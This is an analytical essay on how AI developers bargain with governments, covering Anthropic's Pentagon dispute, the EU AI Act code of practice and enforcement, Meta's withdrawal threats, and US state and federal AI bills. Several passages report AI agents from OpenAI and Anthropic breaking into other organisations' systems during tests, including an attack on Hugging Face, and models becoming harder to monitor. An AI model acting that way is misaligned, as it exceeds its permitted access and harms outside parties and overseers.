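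A credible refusal only removes one of the other side's options. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Pentagon values Claude without restrictions at 100, a rival's model without restrictions at 90, and Claude with the two exclusions at 80. If Anthropic refuses to sell Claude without restrictions, the Pentagon buys the rival's model. If the Pentagon values having no advanced model at only 40, it would have accepted the exclusions had every developer insisted on them.

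The record fits this explanation well. Hegseth mentioned his other vendors at the decisive meeting. The Pentagon had already chosen Google, OpenAI and xAI for its new AI platform, and OpenAI reached its agreement on the day of the deadline. But the other vendors' models were not perfect substitutes. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and he would have had little reason to consider compelling Anthropic to supply it if another model had worked as well.

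The existence of rival suppliers also doesn't explain why the Pentagon didn't keep Claude for most work and use another model for the two excluded purposes. The Pentagon's public stance is part of the reason. Hegseth had ordered the same clause into every AI contract, so an exception for Anthropic would have encouraged other suppliers to ask for their own. He also said the dispute was about who held "veto power" over the military, which made even a narrow exception look like a surrender. Both sides had publicly committed to incompatible positions, which bargaining theory predicts can lead to deadlock.

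Michael's email of March 4 shows, however, that the two sides were still exchanging drafts five days after Hegseth called his decision "final". They may have been close to wording that each could present as consistent with its position. It isn't clear why the talks ended. Anthropic received the designation letter that day, and a news site published Amodei's memo, which accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of "straight up lies" about their agreement. Either event could have made a compromise harder.

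The government's power to punish explains the size of Anthropic's losses better than it explains Anthropic's failure to win its terms. Even a customer without that power would have ended the contract. The threat of punishment was meant to make Anthropic concede, and it didn't. Lin suggested that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by accepting the terms, because the government later argued that it would have feared tampering "regardless" of its contractual rights. A company that expects punishment either way has less reason to give in. But Hegseth had offered to spare Anthropic if it agreed, and the later argument came from lawyers defending a decision already made, so it is probably weak evidence of what either side expected in February.

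### When firmness counts against you

The steps that made Anthropic's position firmer also gave the government reasons to exclude it. Amodei's public statements made it harder for Anthropic to back down, because customers and staff would have noticed. Michael's memo listed those statements among the reasons not to trust the company.

The restrictions built into Claude had a similar effect. A negotiator can waive a contract clause quickly, but Anthropic has to train a replacement model to change how Claude behaves. A regulator who worries that developers will abandon their promises should welcome such restrictions, yet the D.C. Circuit treated them as grounds for concern, since a supplier that can train a model to refuse some tasks might train it to refuse others. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas called Anthropic's manipulation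 of Claude a "certainty", not merely a risk.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out two weaknesses in this reasoning. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after installation, and Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals. Lin describes one of those refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the ordinary commercial model. But the court could still worry about the next version, which Anthropic would also train.

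The two exclusions at the centre of the dispute were among Anthropic's less secure restrictions, because they were only contractual. If the Pentagon had accepted them, Anthropic couldn't have checked whether it complied, because Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. It would have learned of a breach only through a leak, an investigation or an official's admission. So winning the negotiations might have protected the public less than the length of the dispute suggests.

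### Losses and gains

Anthropic lost its Pentagon contracts and the right to sell to contractors for use in their Pentagon work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about dealing with it. A venture capital firm associated with Donald Trump Jr. abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

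The largest loss figures are less certain. Anthropic told Lin that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", but it made that forecast while seeking an injunction, which then blocked the widest measures. According to Reuters, Anthropic says the Pentagon's designation has cost it billions in lost business. Some contractors may have gone further than the law requires. The National Law Review says it is unclear whether the ban covers uses such as an accounting tool that indirectly supports a defence contract, so a cautious contractor may drop Anthropic's products entirely.

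The D.C. Circuit doubted that the designation had done lasting harm, because Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. The rise shows that the company survived it, but not that the refusal made the company more valuable. Demand for its models could have raised the valuation anyway, and the valuation might have risen further without the exclusion.

It is also hard to judge how the refusal affected staff, whose resignations could have made a retreat damaging. Anthropic told the court that giving up the exclusions would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it, which suggests that its leaders expected a retreat to cause trouble inside the company. But because Anthropic never retreated, we don't know how many employees would have left. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic,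 so they evidently cared about the issue, yet they were working for companies that supplied the Pentagon.

Anthropic continued to deal with the government after the refusal. In April senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had withheld from the public. News reports that month said NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it. In September Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the president, who had called its staff "nut jobs". Officials wanted Mythos because it was unusually capable, so these dealings are evidence that a product with few substitutes gives a developer leverage, but not that the refusal did.

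### The next company to refuse

Courts affect bargaining because they determine how much of a threatened punishment a company should expect to suffer. Suppose a developer would lose a contract worth 10 if it refused the government's terms, and staff and customers worth 30 if it accepted them. Refusing would also bring a government ban, from which the developer would lose another 60 if the courts upheld it. If the developer thinks the courts have a one in four chance of upholding the ban, its expected loss from refusing is 10 + 15 = 25. This is less than 30, so it refuses. If the chance rises to two in three, the expected loss is 10 + 40 = 50, and it accepts.

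The D.C. Circuit's decision raises that chance for any supplier whose terms restrict what the government can do with its product. Anthropic similarly argues in its petition that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026). The decision's effects may be hard to see, because there is no public dispute when a company drops a restriction before negotiations begin.

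By contrast, Lin's ruling limits how widely the government can extend a punishment and protects companies that criticise the government. Together, the two decisions make it hard for a company to choose between refusing the government's terms publicly and refusing them quietly. A quiet refusal may provoke less anger and lets officials compromise without embarrassment. But without an audience, the company could back down more easily, and it would struggle to show that the government punished it for speaking. Anthropic won in California largely because it had spoken publicly.

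A developer would be more likely to get its terms if its main rivals independently insisted on the same restriction, or if its model were so far ahead that the government could not easily replace it. The developer controls neither condition, and a lead may last only until a competitor's next release.

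## Did refusing to sign, or threatening to leave, move the European Union?

Just as the Pentagon could replace Anthropic with another supplier, a developer that dislikes a European law can threaten to give up its European customers. Developers have also taken the milder step of declining to sign a voluntary code that the European Commission, the EU's executive, wants them all to sign. Neither tactic has won a visible concession on the rules for frontier models. The EU did postpone other parts of its AI law in 2026, but these tactics probably had little to do with it.

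### When is leaving worth it?

A threat to leave is credible if complying with the rule would cost the company more than the market is worth to it. The regulator must also know this, or she will pass the rule anyway.

Suppose a developer earns 100 a year in the EU, of which 10 comes from a voice assistant. It won't leave the EU over a rule on all its products that costs it 30 a year. But if a rule on voice assistants alone costs 30, it will withdraw the assistant, giving up 10 to save 30. A company can therefore threaten more credibly to withhold one product than to leave the EU.

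Rules elsewhere also affect how much a company gains by leaving the EU. A company that leaves to avoid writing a safety framework gains little if California requires one anyway.

### Altman's remark

In May 2023 Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's draft AI Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't. He worried that the law might class ChatGPT and GPT-4 as high-risk systems, which face some of its strictest requirements. Two days later he wrote on Twitter that the company had no plans to leave.

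Officials had good reason to doubt that OpenAI would leave. At the end of March, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It then added privacy notices and an age check, and restored the service within a month. Since OpenAI had just made these changes to return to one member state, it was unlikely to abandon all 27 over a draft whose costs nobody yet knew.

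Altman's remark had no visible effect on the law. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the Act, replied that there was no point in attempting blackmail. In June the European Parliament adopted its version by 499 votes to 28. That version kept the duties its committees had backed before Altman spoke, which applied to makers of *foundation models* (large models that others can adapt).

OpenAI had also been lobbying in private. In June 2023, Time magazine reported, based on documents it obtained from the Commission, that the company had sent officials a white paper in September 2022. In it, OpenAI argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, even if customers could put it to high-risk uses. Parliament's text didn't class all such systems as high-risk and gave foundation models separate duties instead, so OpenAI got much of what it wanted on this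 point.

This doesn't prove that the white paper caused the concession. Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction, and legislators had their own reasons, since rules written for hiring software poorly suited a model with thousands of uses. But the private lobbying came before the concession and asked for something like it. The public threat came after the committees had settled their position, and Parliament didn't soften that position in response.

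Some of the strongest resistance to binding duties came from member states. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that makers of foundation models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France and Germany had their own developers to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The final Act kept binding duties but let developers use a code of practice to show compliance.

### Two threats that Meta carried out

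Meta has twice carried out a threat to withdraw a service, with very different results. Both times, it blocked news on its platforms to avoid a law that would make it pay publishers.

In February 2021 Australia's parliament was close to passing a law under which an arbitrator could set how much platforms paid publishers for news. Meta, then called Facebook, blocked news for Australian users, along with the pages of some health departments and emergency services. Within a week the government agreed to amend the bill and Meta agreed to restore news. The amendments required the minister to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers and give it a month's notice before applying the law to it. Meta signed deals with several publishers, and the minister never applied the law to it.

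Canada passed a similar law in June 2023. Meta began blocking news there in August, and the block was still in place two years later. The federal government stopped advertising on Meta's platforms but did not repeal the law.

| | Australia | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| When Meta blocked news | Before the final vote | After the law had passed |
| Which platforms the law covered | Those the minister chose | Those that met criteria in the law |
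| How long the block lasted | About a week | More than two years |
| What Meta paid publishers | Sums agreed in private deals | Nothing under the law |

Timing explains part of the difference. Australia's government could amend a bill still before parliament, while Canada's would have had to amend a law it had just passed. The Australian minister's discretion also allowed a compromise in which Meta paid but avoided arbitration.

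But Canada did compromise with Google, which, like Meta, had threatened to remove news. Google kept news after agreeing to pay C$100 million a year, compared with an official estimate of C$172 million. It had a reason to settle because removing news would have made its search results worse. Meta said news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds. Reuters reported in August 2023 that outside estimates showed hardly any change in how much Canadians used Facebook after Meta began blocking news. Meta could therefore carry out its threat without losing much, and any offer that required substantial payments was unlikely to bring it back.

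Meta's success in Australia wasn't final either. In 2024 it said it would not renew its deals with publishers. The government responded by proposing a charge that large platforms would owe whether or not they carried news, but could reduce by paying publishers. Platforms would gain nothing by blocking news under such a rule, so threatening to block it would no longer be effective.

Meta's news block was unusual because publishers lost much more from it than Meta did, so an AI developer would find the tactic harder to copy. Withholding a model puts pressure on officials only if Europeans want the model and can't easily replace it, but such a model probably earns the developer a lot of money in Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a version of its Llama model that could interpret images, blaming unpredictable regulation, but Europeans could still use similar models from its rivals.

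### Signing the code

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most advanced models. The AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign the code, but signing gives them an accepted way to show that they comply.

In its *General FAQ* on the code, the Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code, and says it didn't expect them to have every measure in place on the first day. A company that doesn't sign has to report its own measures and explain how they satisfy the Act, for example by comparing them with the code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Bertuzzi (2025) adds in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial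 signatories released* that signatories could expect smaller fines.

| | Full signatory | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must obey the Act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How it can show compliance on safety | By following the code | By following the code | By justifying its own measures |
| How it can show compliance on transparency and copyright | By following the code | By justifying its own measures | By justifying its own measures |

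A signature is a weak commitment because a company can withdraw it at any time. But withdrawing would attract attention, and the company would then have to justify its measures another way.

Most of the leading Western developers signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by early 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

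Meta announced on July 18, 2025 that it would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainties for developers (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also said that the code's measures went far beyond the AI Act and that Meta shared other businesses' concerns about overreach (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*).

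If the code does go further than the Act, refusing to sign can be sensible even for a company that intends to obey the law. Such a company should refuse if it expects the extra measures to cost more than dealing with the additional questions from officials. Meta's refusal is therefore poor evidence that it planned to break the law. It is also poor evidence that the code was too broad, because a company that simply disliked oversight could have given the same reasons.

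xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright chapter was an overreach. By splitting its signature, xAI told officials more than Meta did, since it identified what it would accept as well as what it objected to. But a developer accused of training on copyrighted work without permission would also want to avoid that chapter, whatever it thought about innovation.

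Neither refusal changed the code. On August 1, two weeks after Meta's announcement, the Commission confirmed the code as an adequate way to show compliance. Meta's absence did little damage because its main competitors had signed, so officials could still treat the code as normal industry practice. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had refused too, the Commission would have had to examine each company's own measures and would have had a stronger reason to renegotiate.

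Companies that objected to the timing of the AI Act, including Mistral, still signed the code. In 2025, Mistral and other European firms asked for a two-year delay, which the Commission declined, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*.

### What the Commission could do before August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime it relied on conversations with developers. These conversations, which it calls *technical compliance dialogues*, are still its first choice, according to its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

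The limits of this approach became clear in spring 2026, when officials wanted to examine models that were unusually good at cyberattacks. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but European regulators still depended on companies volunteering such access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. Anthropic, also a signatory, faced pressure over Claude Mythos Preview and declined to meet members of the European Parliament to discuss it, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that a Commission spokesperson said the EU would "ensure" access from August if it needed it.

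Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* notes that Anthropic offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency. The approaching enforcement date may have encouraged the offer, but so may defenders' need to use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems. Either way, signing the code hadn't been enough to get officials the access they wanted.

### The first requests

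On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand information and model access, order a company to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29 and describes two sets. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published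 summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

The second set went to companies that had failed to do something specific and had stayed away from the talks. The Commission doesn't seem to have chosen them based on whether they had signed the code. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the Commission left some developers out of the first set because it had already been in close contact with them. So cooperation spared some companies a formal request, as the Commission had suggested it would. But the Commission did not name the recipients, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta or xAI received more questions than similar companies that had signed.

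### Laboratory incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that attracted the closest public scrutiny, were full signatories. Their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026).

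On November 6 the Commission sent the two companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026)).

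The companies may have a legal defence, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers think this prevents the Commission from acting on the incidents. The opposing argument is that if an agent breaks into another organisation during a test, its developer may have failed to assess risks as the Act requires. The exemption makes more sense for an experiment that stays inside the laboratory than for one that harms outsiders, but a court might read it broadly. Until this is settled, the developers have less reason to fear a fine.

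In early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month or in January, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced a fine or a formal finding against either company.

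A signature doesn't protect a company from investigation after a serious incident. It may still bring more lenient treatment when there has been no such incident, or a smaller fine at the end of a case, but the Commission hasn't yet decided a case that could show this. The evidence also doesn't show whether Meta's refusal to sign succeeded. Meta avoided whatever the code would have added to its legal duties and has suffered no publicly known penalty for not signing.

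Meta also can't escape the Act's safety duties for a frontier model by publishing its weights. The Act spares open models some of the usual paperwork, but this exemption doesn't cover the most advanced models, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The US government can put more pressure on the EU than American developers can by threatening to leave. After the Commission announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of serious consequences (Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A government can impose tariffs without giving up its companies' European sales, so its threat is easier to believe than a developer's threat to withdraw ChatGPT. Trump's warning didn't stop the Commission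 from sending its requests, but it may affect whether the Commission opens proceedings and how large a fine it is willing to impose.

### Who delayed the high-risk rules?

The European Union retreated most clearly from the AI Act's original timetable with the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants or helps run power grids.

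| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Used in sensitive areas such as hiring, policing and infrastructure | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The official reason is that the technical standards and other support that companies need weren't ready (Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*). The lack of standards was a real problem, because the Act sets broad requirements and the standards are meant to translate them into tests a manufacturer can run. The European standards bodies were due to finish them in 2025 but did not. Without the standards, a maker of medical software could spend heavily on compliance and later find that it had measured the wrong things.

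Missing standards don't fully explain why the EU chose to delay the rules, though. The Commission could have kept the original dates and promised leniency for a year, as it had with the code of practice. Instead, it proposed in November 2025 that the rules start once the standards were ready, with the new dates as the latest possible start. The adopted law has fixed dates, so companies get the full delay even if the standards are ready early.

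In the summer of 2025, the Commission turned down European firms' request for a two-year delay. That September, Virkkunen still opposed a delay but stressed that the standards had to be ready (MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*). Two months later, the Commission proposed the Omnibus. It may have changed its mind because of sustained lobbying, or because the standards were still missing after two more months.

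Member states pressed for a delay too. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in June 2025, and France and Germany publicly asked for a one-year postponement the day before the Commission published its proposal. The text must have been largely finished by then, so their public request can't have prompted it, though they may have made the same request in private. Many governments also had a practical reason to want a delay, because they were late in appointing the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

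The duties that the Omnibus left unchanged are better evidence of frontier developers' influence. If the developers' threats or refusals had been decisive, legislators would probably have eased the duties that weigh most heavily on those companies. But the duties for general-purpose models had already taken effect on schedule, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them six days after the Omnibus took effect. Legislators were also stricter than the Commission on a duty that directly affects developers, giving companies until December 2, 2026 to start marking AI-generated content, two months less than the Commission had proposed.

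Unfinished standards therefore seem to be the best explanation for the delay. They gave European companies and governments a respectable reason for a postponement that many of them already wanted. The public record can't show how much their pressure added, because the companies, the governments and the standards bodies all pointed towards a delay.

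## Have developers' public positions changed American rules?

Developers have had more visible success with American bills than with the European AI Act, mostly when they asked legislators for specific amendments. They often make these requests in public letters, so anyone can compare them with the next version of the bill. A match doesn't prove influence, because several groups may want the same change. The evidence is stronger when a bill's sponsor says whose proposals they accepted, but this is rare.

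### California's first attempt

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, and guard against disasters such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The state attorney general could have sued developers that didn't comply.

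On July 23 Anthropic sent a letter offering to support the bill if legislators amended it. The company objected that the state would be enforcing precautions that nobody yet understood well. It wanted companies to choose their own safeguards and be held responsible if a catastrophe followed. An Assembly committee amended the bill on August 15.

| What Anthropic asked for | What the August amendments did |
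|---|---|
| Drop the planned state agency for frontier models | Dropped it |
| Stop the state from suing over weak precautions before any harm, except in narrow cases | Limited fines to cases of actual harm or imminent danger, but still let the state seek court orders |
| After a disaster, let courts weigh the quality of the company's safety protocol | Adopted this, with a duty of "reasonable care" |
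| Drop the duty on cloud companies to identify customers who buy enough computing power to train such a model | Kept the duty |

Wiener said publicly that he had accepted several, but not all, of Anthropic's proposals. This is the best-documented case of a developer changing an American AI safety bill. As a leading developer, Anthropic could help him by contradicting opponents who called the bill unworkable.

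The legislator got less support than he might have hoped for. On August 21, Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now likely outweighed its costs, but that the company wasn't certain of this. A legislator who weakens a bill in return for support should agree beforehand on what form that support will take.

OpenAI opposed the bill outright. In a letter to Wiener, also dated August 21, its chief strategy officer argued that Congress should regulate frontier models and that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the bill covered any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based. OpenAI could therefore have avoided the bill's requirements only by giving up its Californian customers.

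Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. OpenAI got the outcome it wanted, but Newsom rejected its main argument, writing that California might well have to act alone if Congress didn't. He said he vetoed the bill because it singled out the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and so could give the public a false sense of security.

That was probably not his only reason, since the law he signed a year later also puts most of its duties on the largest developers. Earlier in September he had said he worried about a chilling effect on the industry. Google, Meta, venture capital firms and several Democratic members of Congress had lobbied against the bill. Industry opposition as a whole may well have influenced his decision, but there is no evidence on record that OpenAI's letter did.

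### What California and New York left out

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. They recommended transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and checks by outsiders. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. It doesn't include SB 1047's shutdown requirement or its duty to prevent disasters.

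A draft from July 2025 would also have required annual outside audits starting in 2030. Legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The change suited every large developer, but no public statement establishes which of them, if any, brought it about.

In August 2025, OpenAI asked California Governor Gavin Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law lets state officials accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting in place of the state's. That provision is much narrower than OpenAI's request, and other companies had also asked California to avoid duplicating federal rules, so OpenAI's influence on it is only an inference.

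Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, while several technology trade groups opposed it. Newsom signed it on September 29, a year after his veto. Anthropic also backed New York's RAISE Act and a similar bill in Illinois, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But Anthropic had taken no position when New York's legislature passed a stronger version of RAISE in June 2025, and its co-founder Jack Clark had criticised that version as too broad.

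Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it.

| | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No |
| Highest fine | $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| How the law identifies large developers | What they spend on training | Annual revenue above $500 million |
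| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| New state office to oversee developers | No | Yes |

The amendments brought the act close to California's SB 53. Trade groups and investors had lobbied for a weaker law, and SB 53 helped them because California had just adopted it and leading developers could accept it. An industry that lobbies in many states benefits from each lenient law because it can ask the next state to match that law.

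Federal pressure could also explain the timing. Trump had directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws only days before Hochul signed. A governor who expected a lawsuit also had a reason to prefer terms that another large state had adopted. The public record doesn't show how much each pressure mattered.

### Money behind the positions

In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other donors launched Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports candidates who favour light national rules over state ones. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. Meta created separate committees for state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

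These payments are sunk costs, in Fearon's terms, so they are more reliable evidence than speeches that the donors care about the outcome. But they don't show how much the donors would sacrifice. Anthropic said at the time that its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, so its gift equaled roughly half a day's revenue. The payments also don't reveal the donors' motives.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored RAISE and was running for Congress. The group announced this in November 2025, after the legislature had passed his bill. Attacking him could still warn other legislators against sponsoring similar bills, even though it couldn't undo the vote. Schelling's union had a similar reason to hold firm against a single plant, because it also had to bargain with others.

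Hochul hadn't yet decided what to do with RAISE when the group made its announcement. The warning may have affected her, but she never said so. The influence of political spending is harder to trace than that of a letter requesting amendments, because a legislator who gives in to political pressure has no reason to admit it.

### Reviews that stayed voluntary

Developers' positions have also affected federal policy. In 2025 Congress considered overriding state AI laws without replacing them with national rules. Amodei later wrote that he had "publicly fought against" the attempt, as Zvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The Senate rejected the proposal overwhelmingly, but Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had also opposed it, and they had more influence over Republican senators than Anthropic did.

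In May 2026 Trump was about to sign an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for testing new models, but he postponed it. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) cites a Politico report that David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, warned that voluntary vetting would work like a licensing system and slow releases. Sacks also worried that a later administration could easily make the vetting mandatory.

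His second worry makes sense. Once developers are used to submitting their models and the government has hired people to test them, making testing mandatory takes little more than a change in the law. An official who wants mandatory testing could support a voluntary scheme for this reason.

Trump signed an order in early June anyway, inviting developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with trusted partners. OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with the government on tests, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to do so in May. According to a New York Times report summarised in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed by late June, and officials were pressing it by email.

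Meta's refusal didn't change the scheme's terms. As with the European code, Meta was the only holdout, so it had little leverage. The refusal does show that a government can do little to a company that declines a voluntary request.

In August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to end confusion about how it would treat frontier models. It kept the resulting rules private, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, and smaller developers complained. Secrecy also weakens the rules, because customers and voters can't hold a company to terms they haven't seen.

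Officials were also considering a permanent reviewer. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-run organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA supervises more than 3,000 firms, which help fund it, and reports to a federal agency, according to Antena 3's *Mark Zuckerberg a avut o discuție secretă cu Donald Trump, sfârșită prost*. White House officials presented a version of the plan to Trump in mid-August, and separately to Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

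Trump and Zuckerberg discussed the proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog by phone in the week of August 17. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog* reports that Trump made the call, though early headlines attributed it to Zuckerberg. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that Zuckerberg opposed the plan. Politico's other anonymous source said Zuckerberg didn't ask Trump to drop it, only to appoint people who shared Trump's light-touch approach to AI.

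The second request might matter more than the first, because the people who run a reviewing body decide how strict its reviews are. Zuckerberg also argued in an essay that month that delaying a model by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership" over China, so anyone he found acceptable would presumably keep reviews short.

By early September officials were weighing the FINRA model against a voluntary ratings scheme like Hollywood's. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, sees a pattern of proposals for binding review returning as voluntary ones after companies contact the administration. This overstates the evidence, because the testing scheme that Sacks criticised in May was already voluntary, and an industry-run regulator can still impose binding rules. American law requires most stockbrokers to join FINRA, which can fine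 or expel them.

The press reports are good evidence that Zuckerberg objected, but not that his objection changed the plan, which was still under consideration afterwards. Even so, the administration had adopted no binding review by early December, and each time it had a choice, it took the voluntary option. Companies may have caused this, or they may have been arguing for what Trump already preferred.

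### Four positions in one week

In September, two leading developers asked for stricter rules within days of each other. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had been disclosing further break-ins.

On September 9 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that these would include testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting. The company urged Congress to act before it adjourned in December and promised to support state legislation until then. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* adds that the rules would cover only the few companies building the most powerful models and would not restrict open models.

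NDTV calls this a reversal, which is fair for state laws but less so for federal ones, because OpenAI had already published a blueprint for a federal framework in June. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the blueprint's central idea as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law.

The promise to support state bills put some pressure on Congress. Developers and legislators who dislike a patchwork of state laws have more reason to accept a national law if the patchwork keeps growing. OpenAI backed four California bills that day, including some it had previously lobbied against, and Newsom signed two of them within hours. Those two create a framework for independent evaluation and audits, the kind of check that legislators had cut from SB 53. The legislature had already passed both, so OpenAI's announcement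 can't have won them any votes.

Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He proposed three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside frontier developers, with access close to that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with help from their governments.
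- Democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

Amodei also wanted legislation. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an article in The American Conservative that is hostile to the proposal, quotes him as writing that regulating every American frontier company would be the most effective method because it would cover those unwilling to cooperate.

The second step created the legal difficulty. One version would set checkpoints. For example, a model able to break into software on its own could go no further until it passed specified safety tests. Developers might also limit how much computing power they used or how far they let AI improve itself. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions" (Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*).

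According to the law firm Holland & Knight, competitors who agree to produce less usually break American antitrust law, whatever their motives, and a court might treat an agreement to slow AI development the same way. An agreement to share safety research while each company sets its own schedule would be much easier to defend. In June, before the summer's attacks, Anthropic had written that the world should have the option of a coordinated pause, and Felstead (2026) pointed out that antitrust law might prevent one.

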